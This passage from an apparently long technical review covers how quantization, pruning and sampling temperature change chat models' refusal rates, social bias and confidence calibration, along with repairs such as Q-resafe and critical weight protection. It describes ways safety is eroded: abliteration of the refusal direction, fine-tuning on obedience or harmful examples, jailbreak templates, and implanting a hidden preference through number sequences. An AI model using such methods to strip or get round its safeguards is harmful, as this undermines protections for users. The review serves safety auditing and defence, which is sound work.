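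| Q4_K_M, a common llama.cpp format | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model's rate, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M uses more bits per weight, but this does not explain the difference for Qwen2.5-3B, because default rounding with smaller groups also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still made that model 4.1 points more compliant.

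General damage to the models does not explain the shifts either. MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most in every model but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate. Among the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood under default rounding, but its rate shifted the most.

MXFP4 is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the pattern account. In Llama, its errors were almost unrelated to those of default rounding, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07, yet it changed compliance in the same direction and by more. Perhaps only a small part of the error affects refusal, and a similarity computed over all the weights hides it.

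### The refusal direction

Earlier research had traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in their activations. Kaya measured how far each build moved along it. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h holds the activations just before the model generates its next token, the projection is

$$h \cdot r = \sum_i h_i r_i,$$

and a higher value should go with more refusal.

As expected, the real error lowered the projection by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B, which became more compliant, and raised it by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, which became less compliant. The mirrored errors had the opposite effects.

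Across all the builds, however, the projection predicted compliance poorly. One Gaussian error lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.66 without making the model significantly more compliant. When Qwen2.5-3B opened its own replies, the 4-bit build lowered the projection by 1.42, but compliance did not change significantly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the doubled error produced the largest fall in compliance but moved the projection in the opposite direction from the one expected. The correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama (barely significant).

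### An implanted preference

Masud and Shefa (*Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, 2026) used similar controls on a harmless behaviour in a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal with about 55% probability, compared with 17% for control models trained on neutral sequences.

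Rounding to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, the HQQ method raised the probability to 61–67% and the NF4 method lowered it to 28–30%, although their errors differed in size by only about 4%. Masud and Shefa then shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, as Kaya did. Depending on the shuffle, the gap between the trained and control models ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size.

A preference learned from text that openly praised pandas was much steadier, staying between 0.64 and 1.19 times its original strength across the same rearrangements. Developers also train refusal openly, so refusal may behave more like this preference. But the open training also changed the weights less, and Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the smaller change or the kind of training made the preference steadier.

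## Audits of quantized and pruned chat models

A chat model that refuses harmful requests well usually refuses about as often after quantization to 4 or 8 bits. Audits that gave the same harmful requests to compressed models and their originals found larger losses when the original was already weak at refusing, when the model was quantized to 2 bits, when the requests were not in English, and when the quantization method also retrained the model. Estimates of these losses vary, and much of the variation comes from how the audits measured refusal.

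### Rounding and sampling temperature

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also used six temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A panel of six models judged about 2,000 replies from each of the 161 configurations.

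Rounding to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before rounding, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Random noise could explain this rise only if SmolLM3 had narrowly refused far more attacks than it had narrowly complied with.

Temperature affected consistency more than rounding did. In the vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Rounding and temperature did not amplify each other. An index that is positive when the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

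Other work confirms that sampling alone changes many decisions. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, models refused under some settings and complied under others. The effect of temperature on average harmfulness depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Llama-based models always gave more harmful replies on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

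### No consistently safest method

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares four quantization methods whose bit counts don't fully describe how they differ. AWQ and QUIK round individual weights to an evenly spaced grid, though QUIK leaves the most important values unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# use vector quantization, which replaces a group of weights with the nearest entry in a codebook.

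The researchers wanted questions hard enough to show differences between the builds, so they had GPT-4o score, out of 100, how likely a model would be to decline each question in an existing safety benchmark. They dropped questions that scored below 50 and removed poor ones by hand, which left 1,067. Gemma 2 27B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 92% of the time. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

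| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QuIP# at 4. In an expanded version of the study, with 66 quantized models, again no method was consistently safest. Quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt, produced the least safe models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Kharinaev and colleagues also found larger models behaved more consistently across methods than smaller ones.

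Five linguists labelled the replies of four Llama versions by hand. They rated 7.4% of the original's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK version and 13.5% for the 2-bit QuIP# version. The 2-bit version also produced gibberish or repeated text in 6.3% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the original. The linguists rated 78.8% of the 2-bit version's replies safe, while the automatic judge rated 84.3% safe. This gap was half as large for the original, so the judge may have misclassified some of the gibberish or repeated text as safe.

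The same study shows that a multiple-choice test can be a poor measure of refusal. One of the four Llama versions was "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals. The linguists rated 37.0% of its replies unsafe. Yet it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, which asks models to pick the safe answer from a list, the same as the original model. It scored 24 points higher than the original in the category on illegal activities.

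At very low precision, a chat model may also stop responding properly to the chat format. Developers wrap each turn of a conversation in special markers and train the model to refuse within that format. A model that responds poorly to the markers might continue the text of a harmful request instead of declining it. *Quantization Breaks the Format*, which Kaya cites, is about this kind of failure in models that run on phones and other small devices.

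### Quantization that includes training

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest safety losses. The team, which overlaps with the one that tested approximate activations, quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and measured attack success on AdvBench. AWQ only rounds the weights. The other three also train the model on example conversations: AQLM after rounding, LLM-QAT during rounding, and QLoRA by training small add-on matrices while the rounded weights stay fixed.

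Chen and colleagues used three sets of ten examples each. The first contained ordinary conversations from the public UltraChat dataset. The second contained harmless-looking instructions with replies that encourage the model to obey, often by giving it a new identity. The third paired harmful requests with harmful replies. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded at 4 bits. On the original models, 0.3% of attacks succeeded for Llama-2 and 9.2% for Gemma.

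| Model | Method | Ordinary examples | Obedience examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-7B | AQLM | 25.3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-7B | LLM-QAT | 20.7 | 68.4 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-7B | QLoRA | 39.4 | 68.6 | 61.3 |

The paper's text differs from a few of these cells by up to 15 points, so it is unclear whether the obedience examples or the harmful ones did more damage, but both did far more than ordinary conversations. Usefulness barely suffered. With ordinary conversations, Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality scored out of 10, fell from 6.65 to 6.40 under QLoRA and rose slightly under LLM-QAT.

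Training probably caused most of this damage. With ordinary examples, the 8-bit QLoRA build of Llama-2 fulfilled 41.7% of requests, almost as many as the 4-bit build. Rounding errors are about sixteen times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so the 8-bit build should have been much safer if rounding were the main cause. Chen and colleagues do not report a control that trains the 16-bit model on the same ten examples.

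*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separated the effect of the training process from the effect of new content. It put models through the same process, including quantization and add-on matrices, but trained them on replies the models had written themselves, so they learned nothing new. Safety improved after one pass through the data and ended only slightly below its starting point. Training on new content reduced safety much more.

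In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues compare an attack success rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-2 with 0.3% for the original, but only the 42.4% comes from varying the sampling settings as an attack. Under the same settings, the original scored 25.1%. Averaged over six settings, the 4-bit build scored 11.8 points above the original and the 8-bit build 10.0 points above it. Here too the 8-bit build did almost as badly as the 4-bit one, but this time training cannot explain it. Kaya found shifts roughly proportional to the size of the error, which would mean a shift of less than one point at 8 bits. Some other difference between the original and the builds, perhaps in the software, may account for much of the gap.

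### Korean and Arabic

Al Hakim and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five compression methods and several prompt sets. On English requests, most compressed models behaved much like their originals. Excluding one broken model, attack success rose by at most 2.9 points on the 939 Do-Not-Answer prompts and 2.7 points on the 300 HEx-PHI prompts.

The losses were larger on MultiJail, which has the same harmful requests in several languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or nonsensical). The table gives the percentage of safe replies for the original models and their 4-bit versions.

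| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
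| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

Every 4-bit build gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic, while four of the six gave as many or slightly more in English. Models usually get less safety training in Korean and Arabic, so more of their refusals in those languages may have small margins. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* points out that quantization methods use a small sample of text to allocate their limited precision. If that sample is mostly English, rounding may also do more damage to the weights that other languages rely on. Al Hakim and colleagues did not vary the sample, so their results cannot show whether it matters.

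The percentage of safe replies can fall without harmful replies becoming more common, because invalid replies also lower it. The GPTQ build of Llama, which had the largest drop in Arabic, also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench. Quantization had probably damaged the model more generally, and nonsense may have replaced some of its safe replies.

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that dynamic methods, which choose their scales while the model runs, are more stable than static ones, which fix them in advance, but the number of bits explains most of this pattern. Both of their dynamic methods used 8 bits, while two of the three static ones used 4. The third static method, SmoothQuant at 8 bits, was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

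Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant answered every prompt with irrelevant or invalid text, and the classifiers for Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI both counted all of these responses as successful attacks. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute this breakdown in output to sudden spikes in the activations of models of this type, which make the rounding very coarse. They left the model out of their later analysis.

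### Social bias

The same study measured stereotypes in five languages, and the average scores mostly changed little. Bias scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, on the questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The working builds' scores on these questions shifted by at most about 0.01. Some builds became slightly less biased on one test and slightly more biased on another.

Hua and colleagues found that averages like these can hide many answers that switch between biased and unbiased. In their audit of 13 datasets, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. To test whether uncertainty caused the switching, they altered it through preference training and concluded that it did. Models quantized to 4 bits changed 4 to 6 times as much as those quantized to 8 bits.

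Test format affects the results for bias, as it does for refusal. According to Tech Policy Press, compressed models do fine on standard short-answer tests but produce stereotypes in open-ended writing in every language tried. Tech Policy Press argues that any legal requirement for a safety evaluation should specify open-ended, multilingual tests, since developers will otherwise reasonably choose the short-answer ones.

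### Pruning

Early work suggested that removing some weights could make a model safer. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three models with 7 billion parameters using a method called Wanda. It scores each weight by its size and by how strongly the input it multiplies tends to be active:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and X_j lists the values of input j over a sample of text. For the weights 0.70, −0.26 and 0.03 with inputs 2, 2 and 4, the scores are 1.40, 0.52 and 0.12, so the third weight goes first. If the third input were 40, its weight would score 1.20 and the second would go instead. Pruning by size alone would still remove the third.

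Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers, where the effect on safety was greatest. They inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates to make 2,250 prompts, and trained GPT-3.5 on hand-labelled replies to judge the responses. Llama-2-Chat became more resistant as they removed up to 20% of the weights, and refusals rose by 8.5% on average. With 30% removed, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

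The pruned models' greater resistance to jailbreaks probably did not come from being too damaged to comply. The judge counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, so gibberish would have made the pruned models look less safe. Perplexity rose only from 6.94 to 7.16 at 20% pruning, though the score on school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. Hasan and colleagues found that the pruned model's attention was more concentrated, and they suggest that the story in a jailbreak prompt distracted it less.

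Their other tests offer weaker support. When they put AdvBench requests into the templates, the original Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 and the model with 20% of its weights removed refused 5,706. They tested optimised suffixes on only ten requests. The attack succeeded on four with the original model, none at 30% sparsity and four at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the drop to none, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 0.09.

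*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared pruning with quantization on a broad test of trustworthiness. As Al Hakim and colleagues summarise it, quantization was generally the safer of the two, and at 4 bits or more it preserved or improved the fairness of Llama-2 models.

There is little newer evidence on refusal after pruning. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) tested models meant for phones and similar devices after removing their smallest weights. Some of the small models soon stopped refusing, but Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safety when 20% of its weights were removed. The paper suggests that refusal depends on many small weights, which this kind of pruning removes first. If so, the models must differ greatly in how they store refusal, since pruning had so little effect on Gemma. Neither this result nor the one from 2024 supports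 a general rule about how much pruning is safe.

### Why the audits disagree

Two audits both tested Llama-3.1-8B quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, so comparing their results shows how much the prompts alone can matter. In the table, a positive number means the compressed model was less safe than the original.

| Prompts | Audit | Change towards harm, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, English | Al Hakim and colleagues | −0.7 |
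| Do-Not-Answer, English | Al Hakim and colleagues | −0.1 |
| XSafety, English | Kharinaev and colleagues | +0.6 |
| MultiJail, English | Al Hakim and colleagues | +2.6 |
| OpenSafetyMini, English | Kharinaev and colleagues | +3.6 |
| MultiJail, Korean | Al Hakim and colleagues | +5.6 |
| MultiJail, Arabic | Al Hakim and colleagues | +7.2 |

The build looks safe in the first three rows but not in the last three. Kharinaev and colleagues made OpenSafetyMini by selecting 1,067 harder questions from XSafety, and the change grew from 0.6 points on XSafety to 3.6 on OpenSafetyMini.

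A model's bit count also doesn't fully describe how it was compressed. An audit may call a model "4-bit" whether someone only rounded its weights or also retrained it, and errors from a faulty conversion, like the GPTQ build that Kaya had to exclude, can be mistaken for effects of rounding. Working 4-bit formats differ too. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one format changed 4 of the 19,233 answers that a 27-billion-parameter model had given with at least 90% confidence, and another changed 28. Some software also compresses the attention cache, and Xu and colleagues found that the bit width at which refusal then began to collapse varied widely between model families.

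An audit can detect a safety improvement only if the original model fulfils some harmful requests. In *Q-resafe*, the original Llama-2 fulfilled only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, so its compressed versions could do much worse but hardly better. Audits that use direct requests on models that already refuse reliably will therefore tend to find that compression reduces safety or has no effect. Audits may also find improvements if they use jailbreaks that the original often fulfils.

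The choice of judge also affects the results. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), two judges disagreed on 10.1% of labels, which is larger than most of the shifts in these audits. Using one judge for both models partly solves this, but only if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both. The Gemma build that produced only irrelevant text scored 100% on a HarmBench classifier, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that a similar classifier gave another broken model 0%.

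Most of the audits also lack a null comparison like Kaya's, in which nearly equivalent 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of labels. Suppose 8% of labels change, each equally likely to go either way. The change in the overall rate then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{n}},$$

or 1.6 points for 300 prompts. None of the changes on HEx-PHI, which has 300 prompts, exceeds twice that in any working build. The 17-point fall for one Llama build in Arabic is much too large to dismiss in this way, and so is the doubling of SmolLM3's attack success rate.

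### Patching with Q-resafe

Besides their audit, Chen and colleagues developed a repair that trains a quantized model to imitate its original. It works as follows:

1. Give each training prompt to both models. Label the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected.
2. Score every weight by its importance for these replies, and select the top share, 60% by default.
3. Train the build on the pairs with direct preference optimization, changing only the selected weights.
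4. Round the changes to the build's own format, and select the weights afresh every 1,000 steps.

The score for a weight w is

$$I(w) = \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|,$$

where L is the loss on a reply. It estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.70 with a slope of 0.1 scores 0.07, while a weight of 0.03 with a slope of 4 scores 0.12, so a small weight can matter more than a large one.

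The method needs no hand-labelled replies because it assumes that the original model's reply is better. It therefore passes on the original model's faults along with its refusals. The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama-2 trained on ordinary conversations.

| Share of weights changed | Attack success | Training time, GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
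| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Chen and colleagues describe the repair as adjusting only the most essential weights, but it has to change more than half of the weights to bring attack success close to the original model's 0.3%. The changes are stored in pairs of add-on matrices with a rank of 2,048. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in Llama-2's attention layers, such a pair contains as many numbers as the full matrix.

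The training still takes little compute. Ordinary preference training of the whole QLoRA build reached an attack success rate of 2.4% in 3.8 GPU hours, and Q-resafe reached the same rate in 1.2. For the LLM-QAT build, ordinary training reached 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, and Q-resafe reached 1.6% in 1.2. Both models must also generate a reply to every prompt before training starts.

The repair was less effective under harsher conditions. Attack success was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. When the training examples were harmful, attack success for the patched Llama-2 was about 13 points above the original's, compared with increases of more than 80 points for the worst unpatched builds. The MT-Bench score rose above the original's 6.65, which suggests the extra training did more than undo the damage from rounding.

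For AWQ, Chen and colleagues kept the most important weights at 16 bits, without the training. Under the sampling settings that had produced a 42.4% attack success rate, the rate fell to 25.0%, matching the original model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds an alignment term to the quantization process instead of using a separate repair stage, and it needs no safety dataset.

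### Critical weight protection

Al Hakim and colleagues also keep selected weights at 16 bits, but they try to leave out weights that matter mainly for general ability. They score each weight by

$$S(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(w),$$

where I is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. They compute I_safe on harmful requests from AdvBench and I_gen on ordinary instructions, with β = 1 and 128 examples from each dataset. A similar score covers social bias, and the sum of the two scores determines the ranking. The top 60% of weights stay at 16 bits and AWQ rounds the rest to 4. The method involves no retraining.

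On MultiJail, the protected builds gave these percentages of safe replies:

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

In Korean, Llama scored 15.2% at full precision, 9.6% with plain AWQ and 66.1% with its critical weights protected. Protection cannot explain a jump that large, because removing every effect of rounding would only return Llama to 15.2%. Unless the evaluation differed, the errors in the other 40% of the weights must have pushed it towards refusal or away from invalid replies. Mirroring those errors, as Kaya did, would help separate these explanations. The protected builds did about as well as the originals on AlpacaEval, a test of following ordinary instructions, but Al Hakim and colleagues did not test for needless refusals.

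Their score for choosing which weights to protect has no clear safety advantage over Q-resafe's score. With 60% of Llama's weights protected, attack success on Do-Not-Answer was 4.3% with their score and 3.8% with Q-resafe's. On HEx-PHI, it was 7.3% with theirs and 8.3% with Q-resafe's. Their score did better on some of the bias tests, especially when fewer weights stayed at 16 bits.

The main cost is memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is

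$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 4 = 11.2$$

bits per weight, and the build must also record which weights are which. Protecting only 20% brings the average down to 6.4 bits. Llama's attack success on HEx-PHI was then still below the original's, at 6.7% compared with 9.7%, but its SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points, and Al Hakim and colleagues give no Korean or Arabic results for that setting. A plain 8-bit build takes less memory than the 60% version. In the same tests, the two dynamic 8-bit builds of Llama stayed within 1 point of the original in English, 2 in Korean and 4 in Arabic.

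## Whether stated confidence stays calibrated

Compression can change a model's confidence in its answers as well as the answers themselves. Some systems act on that confidence, for instance by having a person check any answer with confidence below 70%. If the compressed model is right less often than the original but just as confident, more errors will get past that check.

Researchers usually compute confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of asking the model how sure it is. For a multiple-choice question, confidence is the probability of the chosen option. For a free-text answer, it is often the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √0.36 = 0.6. Confidence that a chat model states in words may behave differently.

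### Expected calibration error

The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is

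$$\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.80-0.90| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.05.$$

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but a useless model can score very well. If compression leaves a model 3% confident in its answers and right 2% of the time, its ECE is 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), has the same weakness if it covers only the answers the model chose. It is about 0.02 for this model but can be about 0.2 for a useful one.

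### Better scores from collapsed models

Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve even when compression ruins a model's accuracy. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They quantized the models to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant and AQLM, and pruned single weights, regular patterns of weights and whole layers. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, ECE was lower than the uncompressed model's in 100 of 105 builds. It fell by at most 2.5 points, and some of the largest drops came from builds whose accuracy and confidence had both fallen to almost nothing. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama answered 1.05% of the questions correctly, and its median confidence on questions it had got right before compression was about 0.03.

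The improvements in the working builds show little about raw confidence, because Wu and colleagues recalibrated every model first. They used a fifth of the questions to learn how often answers at each confidence level were right, then corrected the confidence on the rest and measured ECE after that correction.

Wu and colleagues also looked at lost knowledge, meaning questions that the original model answered correctly and the quantized model did not. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 22% of its correct answers. Its median confidence in the new wrong answers was 0.50 for the least-known facts and 0.60 for the best-known. Wu and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on 40 of every 100 answers it gives at 60% confidence, so even a calibrated model will look overconfident if only its wrong answers are counted. Comparing the quantized model's confidence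 with the original's on the same questions would be more informative.

Their most striking figure is hard to reconcile with the recalibration. Under 2-bit OmniQuant, Llama's median confidence on lost knowledge stayed around 40%, although its accuracy fell from 26% to under 2%. Nearly a quarter of all questions therefore went from right to wrong. If the model had at least 40% confidence on half of those, its average confidence over all questions would be at least 4.8%, more than twice its accuracy. The recalibration should have removed most of that gap.

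Wu and colleagues divided PopQA's questions into thirds by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The top third lost a larger share of its correct answers than the bottom third in 93 of the 105 builds, though it usually remained the most accurate. When they removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and about 40% of those about well-known ones. The pattern did not hold on a second dataset, where the top third lost more in only 48 of 105 builds.

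### Collapse with high confidence

A model can also collapse while its confidence stays high. *Bits or permutations?* measured raw confidence on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using simple rounding. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

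| Build | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 8-bit | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 3-bit | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3-bit, averaged over four option orders | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Rounding the smaller model to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits its accuracy fell by 14 points, but it was just as confident as before. At 3 bits it did no better than guessing, though its confidence was 77%. Calibration worsened less in the larger Qwen3-1.7B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.24 to 0.28 at 4 bits.

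For the last row, the researchers showed each question with its options in four different orders and averaged the probabilities. Averaging largely cancelled out the 3-bit model's preference for particular letters and left it with low confidence in every option. Its ECE of 0.05 is much better than the original model's when answering each question once, but its answers are still guesses.

The ranking of answers by confidence seems more stable under milder compression. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 across four subjects at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at 5 bits, with the subjects in the same order. The arts fell from best to worst on a different measure, which divides by a score based on accuracy, but Cacioli attributes that change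 to the division.

### Why confidence can move either way

The margin theory suggests why the effect on calibration varies. With two options and a margin of m between their scores, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|m|}}.$$

Noise in the scores produces overconfidence. Suppose the original model scores two answers equally on some questions, so it is 50% confident and right half the time. If rounding randomly adds 1 to the margin between the scores or subtracts 1 from it, the build is 73% confident but still right half the time. Shrinking the margins reduces confidence. Halving a margin of 2, for example, lowers confidence from 88% to 73% without changing the answer. A build may do both, and whether its ECE rises also depends on whether the original was already overconfident.

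The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so the same change in margin moves a confidence near 50% much more than a high one. Adding 0.2 to the margin raises 50% to 55%, but 95% only to 95.9%. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA models quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ. Confidence changed most on answers the original model was unsure of, which would happen even if rounding disturbed every score equally. Calibration error generally rose. For LLaMA-7B, it rose by 4 points from an already high 38 on a test of choosing how a passage continues. On the same test, confidence in wrong answers was about 95% before and after quantization, so most of the overconfidence was already there.

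Compressed vision models have been both better and worse calibrated than the originals. In *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (2023), Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues adapted compressed image classifiers to new datasets by adding a trained pattern of pixels to each image. Pruned networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the unpruned one on all eight datasets. The ECE of quantized networks stayed the same or fell, even at 2 bits, because their confidence fell along with their accuracy. The difference may be due to architecture, since the pruned models were convolutional networks and the quantized ones were transformers.

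*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models that match images with text. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nearly 40% of 20,160 runs with 8-bit weights and activations, but accuracy also improved in only 8.5%. Models trained on carefully selected data often became better calibrated, while ECE rose by 49% in those trained on noisy web data.

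Much of the loss of calibration came from one easily corrected setting, the factor that multiplies all the scores before softmax. When Bouguerra and colleagues retuned it, the average ECE of fully quantized models fell to 1.1%. The original models averaged 6.9%, but they kept the factor from their training, so the comparison does not show that quantization itself improved calibration.

### Decisions to abstain

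Retuning that factor cannot change which option has the highest score, so it cannot undo a flipped decision. This matters when one of the options is to decline to answer. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 4-bit versions of eight models on nine datasets. Depending on the method, ECE was worse than the original model's in 58% to 67% of the 72 model-dataset combinations, and accuracy was worse in 76% to 85%. The 58% figure is weak evidence of harm, since 72 tosses of a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about one time in ten.

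Yang and colleagues' clearest result concerns SQuAD2, where a model has to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. When they used Wikipedia text as the range-setting data for GPTQ, the quantized models agreed with their originals on only 74% of these decisions, and the share of questions classified as answerable moved by 23 points on average. The best data mix raised agreement to 85% and cut that movement to 10 points. Three quarters of its samples were questions on which the original's top two options were close, and the rest were more generic material.

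Choosing doubtful questions probably accounts for little of the gain, because a random selection already reached 83%. The best recipe for SQuAD2 did slightly worse than several others on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the model could not decline to answer.

Developers can instead choose a new confidence threshold for each build. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used labelled examples to choose each threshold, aiming to keep the error rate below a target. The error rate stayed below the target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but the share of questions the models answered was more sensitive to quantization. The paper warns that quantization may invalidate a threshold chosen for the original model.

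### Polynomials that act on probabilities

A language model uses softmax inside attention and at the output. An error in the attention softmax changes later values and so affects confidence indirectly. The output softmax turns the final scores into the probabilities that researchers use as confidence. If a server computes the output softmax under encryption, errors in the polynomial approximation change the confidence directly, even when the chosen answer stays the same. The server can avoid these errors by returning the encrypted scores for the user to decrypt and run through an exact softmax.

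The substitutes that designers have proposed for attention show what could go wrong at the output. *CGF-Softmax* describes one that replaces the exponential with an even power:

$$\frac{x_i^{\,p}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,p}}.$$

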